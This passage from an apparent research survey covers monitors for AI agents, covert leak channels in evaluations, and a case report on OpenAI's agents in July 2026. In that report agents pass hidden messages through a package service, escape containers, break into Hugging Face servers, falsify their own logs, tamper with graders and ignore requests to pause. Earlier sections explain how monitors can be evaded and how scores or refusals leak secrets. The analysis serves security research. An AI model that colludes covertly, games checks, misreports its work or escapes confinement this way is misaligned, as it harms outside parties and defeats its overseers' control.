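Tether runs a shell command in a disposable copy of the file system and observes the result, because the command's text often does not reveal what it will do. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to upload a status report but not a file containing the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the "sensitive" label moved with the data when the agent copied it.

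For each command, Tether records the requests to the operating system and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy. It translates these records into eleven kinds of action, such as "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows all of them, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both.

The researchers proved in Lean that their policy has seven properties for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local machines. The proofs don't cover the translation software, so the researchers tested it by generating many ways of moving the same data and checking whether Tether recognised each one. They also had a language model attack the whole system. The attacks exposed gaps such as hard links, which give one file several names. The model succeeded in 40% of cases against the first version and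 in none against the third.

For the main test, the researchers replayed recorded runs of coding and system administration agents, some of which had a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Claude Code, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. When it also received Tether's policy, it caught 89.2% and wrongly blocked 3.5%.

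Two choices favour Tether in this comparison. The researchers counted only runs whose actions were all of types Tether can follow, which excludes runs that used background processes or databases. They also refined the policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much, so it may block more on unfamiliar tasks.

Of the 74 wrongly blocked runs, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task had not called for, and 7 involved contact with undeclared websites. In the other 17, the agent had read sensitive files, often because it searched a whole folder for a word. Tether could detect that the search had opened such a file but not whether the agent had used its contents, so it blocked later actions as if the agent had used them.

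### Kairos: deciding later

Hempel and colleagues' Kairos can hold actions back, which theory shows makes a monitor more powerful. The agent works in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and a monitor outside the virtual machine handles all file changes and network traffic. The monitor does not distinguish between a tool call and a script written by the agent, so Kairos, unlike FORGE, does not need checks inside the agent's software.

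Kairos checks an agent's actions against a policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and who may receive that data. It refuses an action if a rule forbids it. It releases an action if the values that determine what it does, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to have the data. It holds all other actions while the agent continues working on a temporary copy. Before a held action becomes irreversible, a language model compares it with the user's task and decides whether to allow it. A person can make this decision instead, but neither the person nor the model can override a refusal by the policy.

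In one example, the agent follows an online guide and installs a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so Kairos holds the change. When the agent next saves a version, the script tries to send out the user's private key. The policy blocks the transfer, and the language model, given this evidence, also discards the script.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without protection. When the researchers refused every action that Kairos would have held, attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. Holding actions and using a judge therefore let the agent complete more tasks without a measurable loss of security.

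Kairos did worse in harder tests. On AgentDyn, agents under attack completed 37.1% of their tasks with Kairos, compared with 55.5% without protection. Later steps often depended on something Kairos was holding, and task completion fell further when this happened more than once in a task. Against an attacker that rewrote its instructions after each failure, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

None of these benchmarks tests the virtual machine. Their tools are simulated, so the researchers connected Kairos to them through an adapter. The results measure how well the policy and the judge decide, but not whether an agent could get around the monitor.

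### What is proved, tested and assumed

| | FORGE | Tether | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing base | Checks in the agent's software, record of events, policy engine | Host kernel, tracing and file-system layers, proxy, translation software, Lean | Host, virtual machine, monitor |
| Complete mediation | Assumed | Tested for the actions it can follow | Follows from the design if the virtual machine has no other way out |
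| Tamperproof | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Verifiable | Rules open to analysis, software unproved | Policy proved, translation only tested | Confinement argued from assumptions, judge only measured |

None of the three projects proved that its monitor is tamperproof. This matters more in an evaluation than in ordinary use, because a hostile agent can probe the monitor directly, while an attacker who can only plant text has to act through the agent. FORGE's checks are the most exposed because they run inside the agent's software. Palumbo and colleagues rule out any policy that would let an agent alter the checks, but that is hard to ensure if the agent is allowed to run arbitrary code.

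### The gap between policy and purpose

All these systems make decisions about files, tools, addresses and the origin of data, but users care about an action's purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what people intended, and calls this an open research problem.

In Debenedetti and colleagues' own tests of CaMeL, two attacks were counted as successful, according to *The LLMbda Calculus*. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following a document, and the attacker had changed the document. The payment was in one sense what the user had asked for, and Debenedetti and colleagues consider such cases outside CaMeL's scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews, and AgentDojo's string matching mistook the quotation for a successful attack, which was a flaw in the benchmark rather than in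 CaMeL. Three other systems had trouble with the same few cases, which suggests a limit on tracking information in general. The adaptive attacks that got past Kairos also involved tasks in which the user had delegated authority to a document.

Sistla and colleagues estimate that a monitor would have to understand the content to recognise harm in 28.2% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other. For example, rules about which files an agent may edit would not stop it from adding malicious code to a file it is allowed to edit.

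More detailed policies only partly narrow the gap. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that rules about clicks and keystrokes break easily, while rules about broad goals may give a monitor nothing concrete to enforce. Phone app developers can list the permissions an app needs because its purpose is fixed, but an agent gets a new task with every request. A language model can translate written rules into a formal policy, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that it may omit or invent conditions, so someone has to check the result.

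Alternatively, a model or a person can judge the purpose, as Kairos does with held actions. FORGE can also consult a language model within a rule. In one test, a manager's agent asked when an employee was free, and the first answer mentioned medical appointments. The model detected this, and FORGE blocked the answer until it contained only times. But such a judge can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to persuade it.

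An evaluator is better placed than most users to write a policy, because every agent gets the same task and the evaluator knows in advance which files contain the tests and which program produces the verdict. FORGE's rule for publishing code could be adapted so that a score is released only if the tests ran after the last edit. But such rules, like David and colleagues' contracts, would not have stopped the submission that weakened the Lean checker.

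The change of threat also affects how much of each design an evaluator could use. CaMeL would keep hostile text from changing the plan, but if the planning model itself intended to cheat, only the policy checks could stop it. Kairos's confinement does not depend on the agent's motives, but its checks on individual actions rely on the agent not disguising data to hide its source. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned model might do this.

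Wrongful refusals can also distort the results of an evaluation. A user whose agent is blocked can approve the action or do the work another way, but in a benchmark the refusal may lower the score of an agent that was able to do the task. The error may also affect some agents more than others because they work differently. The size of this effect cannot be estimated from Tether's 4.7%, because a recorded run cannot show whether the agent would have found another route after the refusal.

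## Information leaks that access rules do not stop

A program can leak information without taking any forbidden action, because permitted actions also reveal information to anyone who can observe them. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gives the example of a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Operating systems could already keep such a program away from the customer's other files, but it might still pass the data it was given to the program's owner. Preventing this is the confinement problem. Such a leak usually leaves no evidence, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves wrong results.

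The grader and tests in an evaluation use hidden data that the agent must not learn, either during its own run or from an earlier one. Evaluators have often caught agents using answers that were already public. The evidence for leaks through scores, refusals and shared hardware comes mainly from theory and laboratory experiments.

### Storage channels, timing channels and noninterference

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are easy to prevent, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner can read. Others use things the program needs, such as the bill for its services, which could contain encoded data and which the owner has to see. A fixed format for the bill would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but reducing it to zero would require more far-reaching measures. Even a program that may only read files can send signals if the operating system locks each file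 while it is being read, because another program can check whether the file is locked.

In a storage channel, one program changes something the system stores, such as a file or its lock, and another program detects the change. OpenAI's agents used a simple storage channel in July 2026 when they passed notes to each other through a shared service. In a timing channel, the information is in how long something takes. For example, one program could alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, and another could detect when its own work slows down. Lampson pointed out that such a signal can get through reliably as long as the effect is not zero, although the rate may be very low.

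Lampson's strictest remedy, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This is impractical because even ordinary input and output involve the operating system. Under a milder rule, masking, the customer determines everything that the program puts into any channel that could leak information. For example, the customer would set the bill in advance, and the operating system would hold the program to a fixed pace. A customer who finds this too demanding can accept some leakage and limit its rate. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 paper by Steven Lipner, who concluded that closing storage channels adds little overhead but that closing timing channels seems to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty".

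Noninterference is the property that rules out all these leaks. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, take the definition from earlier work by Goguen and Meseguer: if someone deleted all the secret inputs to a system, people without access to secrets would see no difference. If T is the set of all runs that the system can produce, then

∀t ∈ T ∃t′ ∈ T: secret_inputs(t′) = ∅ and public_events(t′) = public_events(t)

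In words, for every run t, the system must also have a run t′ that has no secret inputs and produces exactly the same public events. In an evaluation, the secret inputs are the hidden data, and the public events are everything the agent can observe.

Schneider showed that a monitor that watches one run at a time cannot enforce a rule that compares runs, so it cannot enforce a rule that a grader's replies must not depend on the hidden answer. Suppose one grader replies "received" to every submission, while another replies "received" if the hidden answer is an even number and "error" if it is odd. A reply of "received" reveals something about the answer only if it comes from the second grader. The agent sends and receives the same messages in both runs, so a monitor of those messages cannot stop one run and allow the other.

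Removing some of a system's possible behaviors can also break noninterference, though it cannot break an ordinary safety rule. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a policy that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If a developer removes the first two options, the system does nothing it could not do before, but it now reveals the secret every time. Making a grader more predictable can therefore introduce a leak.

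An evaluator can look for leaks by running a grader twice with different hidden data and comparing what the agent would see. A difference reveals a leak, but a few matching pairs of runs do not prove that there are none. Any useful score fails this test because it must depend on the hidden data. Full noninterference is possible only if the agent never learns its score, as in SplitBench. An evaluator who returns scores has to limit how much they reveal about the hidden data.

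### How much a score reveals

A pass-or-fail answer carries at most one bit. After k answers, an agent has seen one of at most 2ᵏ possible sequences, so it has learned at most k bits about the hidden data, however cleverly it chose its submissions.

How close an agent can get to that limit depends on the test. Suppose the hidden answer is a whole number below ten million, with every number equally likely. One weak test in Terminal-Bench accepted any file that contained the right number. An agent can put half of the remaining numbers in each file, so each result rules out half of them, and 24 results are enough to find the answer (2²⁴ is about 16.8 million). If the grader accepts only a single number, a failure rules out only that number. On average, the first result then carries about 2.5 millionths of a bit, and the agent would need about five million attempts. The models that guessed hidden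 strings on Cybench faced this second kind of grader.

A numerical score can reveal more. Accuracy on 4,000 hidden labels has 4,001 possible values, so each score can carry up to 12 bits.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this problem in machine-learning competitions, where participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Kaggle, a competition company, rounded these scores to five decimal places and limited how often people could submit. It also ranked final entries on separate data, which made the final ranking more reliable but left the public leaderboard open to inflated scores.

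In a simulation, Blum and Hardt attacked such a leaderboard with random labels. The attacker knew nothing about the task and used only the returned scores to build a final submission. The leaderboard used 4,000 of the 12,000 hidden labels. The final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000. Blum and Hardt proved that with k submissions and n labels, this false improvement can grow at least in proportion to √(k/n).

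### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it is clearly better than the participant's previous best. Let R be the best error rate published so far and η a fixed step. The leaderboard calculates each new submission's error rate on the hidden labels. If that rate is below R − η, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it publishes R again. With a step of 0.01 and a previous best of 0.30, a submission with an error rate of 0.295 gets the reply "0.30", and one with 0.283 gets "0.28".

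The proof counts bits. Because every published improvement is at least about one step, there can be only about 1/η of them. A complete record of the replies therefore needs only a list of the rounds with an improvement and the new value in each. Blum and Hardt show that

B = (1/η + 2) log₂(4k/η)

bits are enough. With 1,000 submissions and a coarse step of 0.1, B is about 183 bits. If the leaderboard simply rounded every score to a multiple of 0.1, the replies could carry up to 3,459 bits. A participant whose choices depend only on the replies can produce at most 2ᴮ different submissions in total, and standard statistics limits the chance that any of them scores misleadingly well on n labels.

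With a suitable step, the difference between the published best error rate and the true one is, with high probability, at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

This bound grows slowly with the number of submissions. With 4,000 labels, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies √(k/n) by 10 but the Ladder's bound by only about 1.13. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n). They left open the gap between this limit and the Ladder's higher bound.

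The drawback is that a participant who makes a small but real improvement sees no change. In a version that adjusts the step automatically, the required improvement depends on how much two submissions differ. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of 4,000 labels, the new one must score about half a percentage point higher. Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition. Only a few of the top ten places changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. But little inflation had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest rankings. The evidence that it resists attack comes from the proof and the simulation.

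The guarantee covers each account separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of labels needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts a participant has. A developer who submits many copies of an agent is similar to a participant with many accounts, unless the leaderboard treats the copies as one participant. The Ladder would also suit training poorly, because an agent in training has to learn from its failures as well as its best results, and the Ladder gives the same reply to almost all of its attempts.

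Neither CAISI's nor AISI's published cases include an agent that reconstructed hidden data from its scores. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related leak. Claude Opus 5 built prediction models for tasks from scientific papers, and the researchers kept the test labels and the grading outside its container. But the documentation they told the agent to read gave the original paper's score for most tasks. In two of 18 five-hour runs, the agent used such scores to estimate its own test score. It obtained no labels, but because the shorter runs had used documentation without these scores, the researchers could not attribute the better performance of the longer runs to computing time alone.

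### What a refusal reveals

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that follows a malicious instruction and tries to open a protected password file. The monitor blocks the attempt, but if the error message is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", it reveals that the file exists, and the agent can report this by email. The email contains no data from the file, so a monitor that tracks where data came from does not flag it. One refusal reveals little, but an agent that tries many file names can map what a system protects, which in an evaluation might show where the tests are.

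Chinaei's defence, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), checks every call between an agent and its tools. It records refusals as well as successful calls, links each refusal to the agent's next call, and blocks that call. ARM cannot detect whether the refusal influenced the agent's decision, so it relies on the order of events.

Chinaei tested ARM on three attacks and compared it with a simpler monitor that checked only whether values had appeared in earlier tool results. ARM blocked all three attacks and the simpler monitor blocked none. Each decision took less than a millisecond. Only one of the attacks involved information from a refusal. Chinaei wrote all three by hand to demonstrate ARM's additional features, and the test used no language model. The test confirms that the rule works as designed, but it doesn't measure how often agents leak information this way or how often ARM would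 block honest work.

Chinaei acknowledges that ARM can block a harmless call just because it follows a refusal, and can miss a leak that the agent delays or spreads over several steps. False alarms could seriously disrupt coding tasks. If an agent tried a forbidden command by mistake and then started a legitimate build, ARM would block the build too.

A monitor could give the same error message for protected and missing files to avoid revealing which files exist, but honest agents would find it harder to correct their mistakes. FORGE explains its refusals for that reason. Keeping hidden data out of the agent's environment avoids this tradeoff, because the monitor then has no protected answers to guard.

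There is some laboratory evidence that agents learn from refusals. Chinaei cites an experiment by Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio in which agents inferred from blocked actions that someone was monitoring them. An agent can also learn from an evaluation that it is being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use.

### Shared hardware

Processors keep recently used data in caches, small, fast memories that several programs share. When one program fills part of a cache, it pushes out another program's data. The second program must then fetch that data from slower memory and can measure the delay. Information can pass between them this way even if the operating system prevents each from reading the other's memory. seL4's integrity proof still holds, because no program has changed any data without authorisation, but secret information may have leaked.

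Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, added defences against these channels to seL4. The kernel gives each program its own part of the larger caches and empties the smaller ones whenever the processor switches between programs. Emptying a cache takes longer when it holds more changed data, and this delay could leak information, so the kernel always waits until a fixed time has passed. Each program also gets its own copy of the kernel. Without these copies, a program could send 395 bits per second through its choice of system calls, even with the caches divided. At that rate, the 24-bit hidden answer "ace" would leak in about 0.06 seconds.

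The researchers measured how much a receiver could learn from each signal on an Intel processor. The table gives the results in thousandths of a bit. Measurement noise produces small values even when nothing leaks, so the last column gives the highest value that is consistent with no leak.

| Shared component | Unprotected | With time protection | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
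| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cache of memory addresses | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

The defences closed most of the channels, and Ge and colleagues consider the leak through the instruction cache negligible. The second-level cache still leaked a measurable amount. Ge and colleagues think the cause was the prefetcher, a part of the processor that loads data before a program uses it. Switching off the prefetcher reduced the leak to 6.4, still above the noise limit of 4.1 for that test. On an Arm processor, the defences closed every channel in the equivalent test.

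These defences reduced performance less than Lipner had feared. Most benchmark programs slowed down by less than 2%, and the largest slowdown in a test of full protection was 5.5%. But Ge and colleagues did not try to close the channel through the memory bus, the connection to main memory that all processor cores share. They thought this was probably impossible on existing hardware. To prevent deliberate signalling, they therefore had to assume that only one of the separated programs runs at a time, which would rule out grading many submissions in parallel on one machine.

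*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) set out a formal model of time protection that connects to seL4's existing information-flow proofs. In September, Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026) reported that the full proof is still incomplete. Sison also described a problem that matters for grading, where work has to pass in one direction without information coming back. If two programs share memory for this purpose, the receiver's reads change the cache, and the sender can detect the change. Copying the data between separate areas of memory closes the channel but adds 19% to 34% of overhead per page. Setting aside part of the cache for shared data wastes space, and an attempt to clear the cache in software still leaked information. Sison's group is now working with a processor whose cache has hardware support for separation.

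No agent used a hardware channel in the cases that CAISI and AISI published, and SplitBench excludes such channels from its threat model. An evaluator can remove much of the risk without a new kernel by comparing answers on a different machine, or after all submitted code on the machine has stopped. Hidden data that must be present while the code runs, such as test inputs, is still exposed to other programs on the same machine.

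### Answers that are already public

Published answers are the best-documented leak. Agents have downloaded hidden labels, looked up solutions to hacking puzzles and copied fixes from a project's revision history. Evaluators can prevent all of this by cutting off the network and removing old files. These measures don't help if the model learned an answer in training, and neither would perfect noninterference between the grader and the agent, because the agent already has the answer when the evaluation starts.

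It is also hard to tell whether a model has remembered an answer or worked it out. Ellington and colleagues did not let their agent use pretrained models, because a model trained on public data might have seen the test set, but the agent was itself such a model. Another of their experiments gives indirect evidence about what it remembered. They gave the agent less and less material for nine tasks and measured how much of the original method's advantage over a trivial prediction it could recover. The median was 88% with the full paper and data, 17% without training data, and zero without the test inputs. An agent that remembered the test labels would not have needed the training data, so widespread memorisation is unlikely. The agent could still have remembered one or two tasks without this showing in the median.

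Evaluators can make remembered answers less useful by generating new test inputs for each run. In the ABS task, the grader could choose a random string and step size and calculate the expected result. An agent that remembered only "ace" would then fail. New inputs do not help if the agent remembers the whole solution. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, an agent that reproduces a published fix from memory will pass on any input.

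## Case report: OpenAI's agents and the ExploitGym scorer, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. They had no direct internet access, and OpenAI had intended to keep them apart from one another. But they could all reach a service OpenAI had provided for installing software, and they used it to exchange messages and eventually to get onto the internet. Much of this effort went into deceiving the test's grader, which did not work the way the agents thought.

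### Two reports with different limits

Two primary accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI published a technical report on its own investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, gave an outside view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI's report covers the training of the models and the events from the first signs in April to the company's response in late July. OpenAI had full access to its own systems, and outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked its key findings. However, it was describing its own failures, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it that week about the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms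 publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and mainly studied the week from July 7 to July 13. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour, but not how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its remedies were adequate. OpenAI did not pay them, but it supplied about $400,000 worth of model use and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

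They worked from 1.2 million message-board entries and about 1,300 transcripts, which record what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They found it for 93, and estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An earlier draft had relied on about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30% of the activity. Only the larger set showed that agents had falsified some records.

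No one could have read all this in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them, although they saw no sign that it had.

### Why the agents had a package service

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a program with a specified vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the benchmark without the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work for its customers.

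Each run had its own container with a command line and other ordinary tools. Separate controls governed the container's network access and were stricter for some workloads than for others. Many tasks require extra software, which developers normally download from public registries. To keep the containers from contacting those registries directly, OpenAI hosted JFrog's Artifactory, a program that fetches packages from the registries and keeps copies. According to OpenAI, this reduced outside access and made installation more reliable. Some workloads could also read web pages through a cache with centrally set rules.

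Other evaluators have made similar compromises. CAISI, for instance, lets agents install software during cybersecurity tasks because legitimate work requires it. But OpenAI's package service had access to the internet and to storage that many agents shared, so the isolation of every container depended on which agent requests the service would carry out.

### From a missing file to Hugging Face

| Date (2026) | Event |
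|---|---|
| May 12 | In a training run, an agent that needs a missing file leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for it |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service; at about this time, an OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights over the service |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide that the run need not stop |
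| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents brings the service down; OpenAI discovers the compromise and rebuilds the service, which erases the messages |
| July 7–8 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume; agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| July 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
| July 11–13 | Agents run code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and download four private code repositories |
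| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19–21 | Agents gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters; an alert leads OpenAI to the cause, and it goes public |

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July runs. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

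The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large budget sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others reserved shared resources, objected to one another's plans and, after a case of mistaken identity, began to sign messages cryptographically. They also interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Most of the attack ended early on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

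OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Responders traced the June 27 alert to agents using the package service as a message board, but the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not understand the board's significance. The monitoring worked both times, and the failure was in how people responded to the results. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

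### What the agents wanted from the grader

The new message board began with a request for help from an agent whose task appeared impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that in about 30% to 40% of tasks, the specified vulnerability cannot be used to reach the flag. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved, perhaps because a model can sometimes obtain the flag by another route.

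Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting anything. OpenAI's grader checked only whether the flag was right, so any of them could have passed by submitting it. Many kept working because the published ExploitGym paper describes a second check, on whether the agent used the specified vulnerability, and their instructions warned that any other approach would fail. The agents inferred that a model would read their transcripts and disqualify them, but OpenAI had never implemented that check.

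The agents came to work together mainly on getting past a grader that did not exist in the form they assumed. They tried three approaches, all of which would count as tampering: replacing the program under attack with an easier one, altering the records of their runs, and interfering with the grading process. By July 13, none of these had produced a general way to pass. Agents had placed altered copies of some target programs in the package service's storage, but neither investigation found any evaluation that had run one.

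Agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, to gather information for other agents. Some of them had already written that they expected disqualification, so they had little to lose. Others described their experiments as altruistic. Everitt and colleagues' definition of an instrumental goal fits this behaviour poorly because it covers only the agent's own reward.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same search, but accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure, on July 21, that the models were looking for the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents were looking for information about the grader. They had Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the grader, compared with 89 for solutions or records of other runs. The grader was the main motive for about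 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, since a record of another run might also reveal how the grader worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but it also reports that in many cases agents continued the attack days after obtaining the correct flag, which is easier to explain if they were worried about the grader.

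The agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, but most carried on anyway. A few refused to take part, and one group dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner because another agent objected that this would be social engineering. The investigators found that three to six agents considered alerting a person, but they found none that tried.

The expected check on conduct, like the warnings that Kouremetis and colleagues tested, deterred only some kinds of cheating. It stopped many agents from relying on an improperly obtained flag, but also gave them a reason to attack the grader and the records.

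### Two accounts of the falsified records

Some agents falsified parts of their own logs. Wijk and colleagues found clear cases in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, and describe all of them as obvious, small-scale tests. They may have missed subtler cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

The two statements may both be true. The investigators found the false entries in transcripts from OpenAI, and they guessed that a grader judging an agent's conduct would have read transcripts of that kind. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use a separate record, although neither report mentions one. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations, so OpenAI's statement about them may refer to training runs or to its later review.

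Altered transcripts would not have changed any score, because the grader read only the flag, but they could have misled the investigation, which used the transcripts as its main evidence. The investigators could compare the transcripts with the message board, but agents might have altered that too. By July 19, before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that hosted it. The investigators think it unlikely that anyone changed the messages in a way that mattered, because agents had little reason to and their earlier attempts had failed.

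### Which requirements failed

Neither report uses the terms Anderson introduced in 1972, so the following table is an interpretation of the reported facts. Some of the failures could fit more than one row.

| Failure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Agents wrote messages to each other through a service meant for installing software | Complete mediation |
| The service contacted the internet for agents that had no access of their own | Complete mediation |
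| Many runs used the same credential | Least privilege, and the assumption that the monitor knows who is asking |
| The service contained several flaws that nobody had known about | Verifiable |
| Agents took control of the virtual machine around their container | Tamperproof |

OpenAI's network controls checked the agents' own connections. On July 9, an agent that had already broken out of its container tried to reach the internet from the surrounding virtual machine, and the controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package service. Like Hardy's compiler, the service used its legitimate authority on behalf of a requester that had none. Nothing checked whether the agent behind the request was entitled to what it asked for.

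The messages are an example of Lampson's confinement problem. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could send them with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and the service's makers had apparently not designed it to keep users from communicating. A rule that agents may install packages would therefore have allowed the message board. To prevent this, OpenAI would have needed a service that agents could read from but not change in ways another agent could detect. That is difficult even in principle if the service stores a copy of each package an agent requests.

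The shared credential made matters worse because the service could not distinguish one run from another, and in June agents used the credential to gain administrator rights. A capability system would have given each run its own token that could be used only to fetch packages. But the shared credential was not essential to the agents. OpenAI removed it from new workloads on July 5 and 6, and agents had a new message board two days later.

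Neither report gives the size of the package service, but it was a general-purpose commercial product that handled several package formats. The agents found flaws in at least three parts of it. OpenAI writes that it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but Anderson's comment on tiger teams also applies to those tests. The service was part of the trusted computing base, whether or not anyone had listed it there, and no one could have analysed all of it.

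The last row concerns the containers. Once an agent controlled the virtual machine around its container, it could alter part of the system that carried out its own commands, which undermines any record or check made there. On July 19, agents also escaped from one of the package service's containers and took over the machine beneath it, using a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. SplitBench's threat model excludes kernel flaws, but this case suggests that evaluators of models with strong cybersecurity skills should not exclude them.

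A mechanism that met all three requirements would have protected Hugging Face but not ExploitGym's scores. The agents derived the hidden flags from material that anyone could read. The grader was also a weak test because it accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it.

### Cheating that training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI used its models to review millions of past runs. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the research model. Most of the cheating was simple, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. But in one of these training runs, agents also probed their environment more and more often for tools and files they were not supposed to use.

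In one example, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only submit inputs and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw in this setup, obtained the original program and copied it into its submission, which received a high reward. In its reasoning, the agent had asked whether this was allowed and decided that it was fine. In another example, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time directly and received the reward.

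The second task was unintentionally impossible to solve without cheating. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says that at the scale of its training it cannot ensure that every problem has a proper solution. When a faulty task is used in training, honest attempts earn nothing and only a workaround can earn a reward. In May, the first message on the board also came from an agent with a faulty task, which needed a file the agent could not get.

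Unauthorised communication developed in a similar way. OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and it believes that these models generalised from this to communicating through improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. The research model had also trained during the weeks when agents were using the first message board. Rebuilding the package service erased the messages but not any habits the model had learned.

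This is stronger evidence than the earlier studies of simulated worlds because it comes from a leading developer's ordinary training. But it rests on OpenAI's account alone, since Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine training. The reviewing models were also looking, in hindsight, for behaviour that was already known. And an increase in cheating during training does not prove that it caused the attack; OpenAI writes only that the rewarded behaviour "may have contributed".

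### How far the case generalises

The incident shows that separate containers and a ban on direct internet connections are not always enough to contain a capable agent. It provides much less evidence about whether a reference monitor that met the three requirements would have worked, because OpenAI did not have one in place.

The case also cannot provide a rate. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those that OpenAI launched, but the others may never have found the board. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts it shared by searching for contact with the board, so the investigators' percentages describe agents that had already joined or at least seen the discussion.

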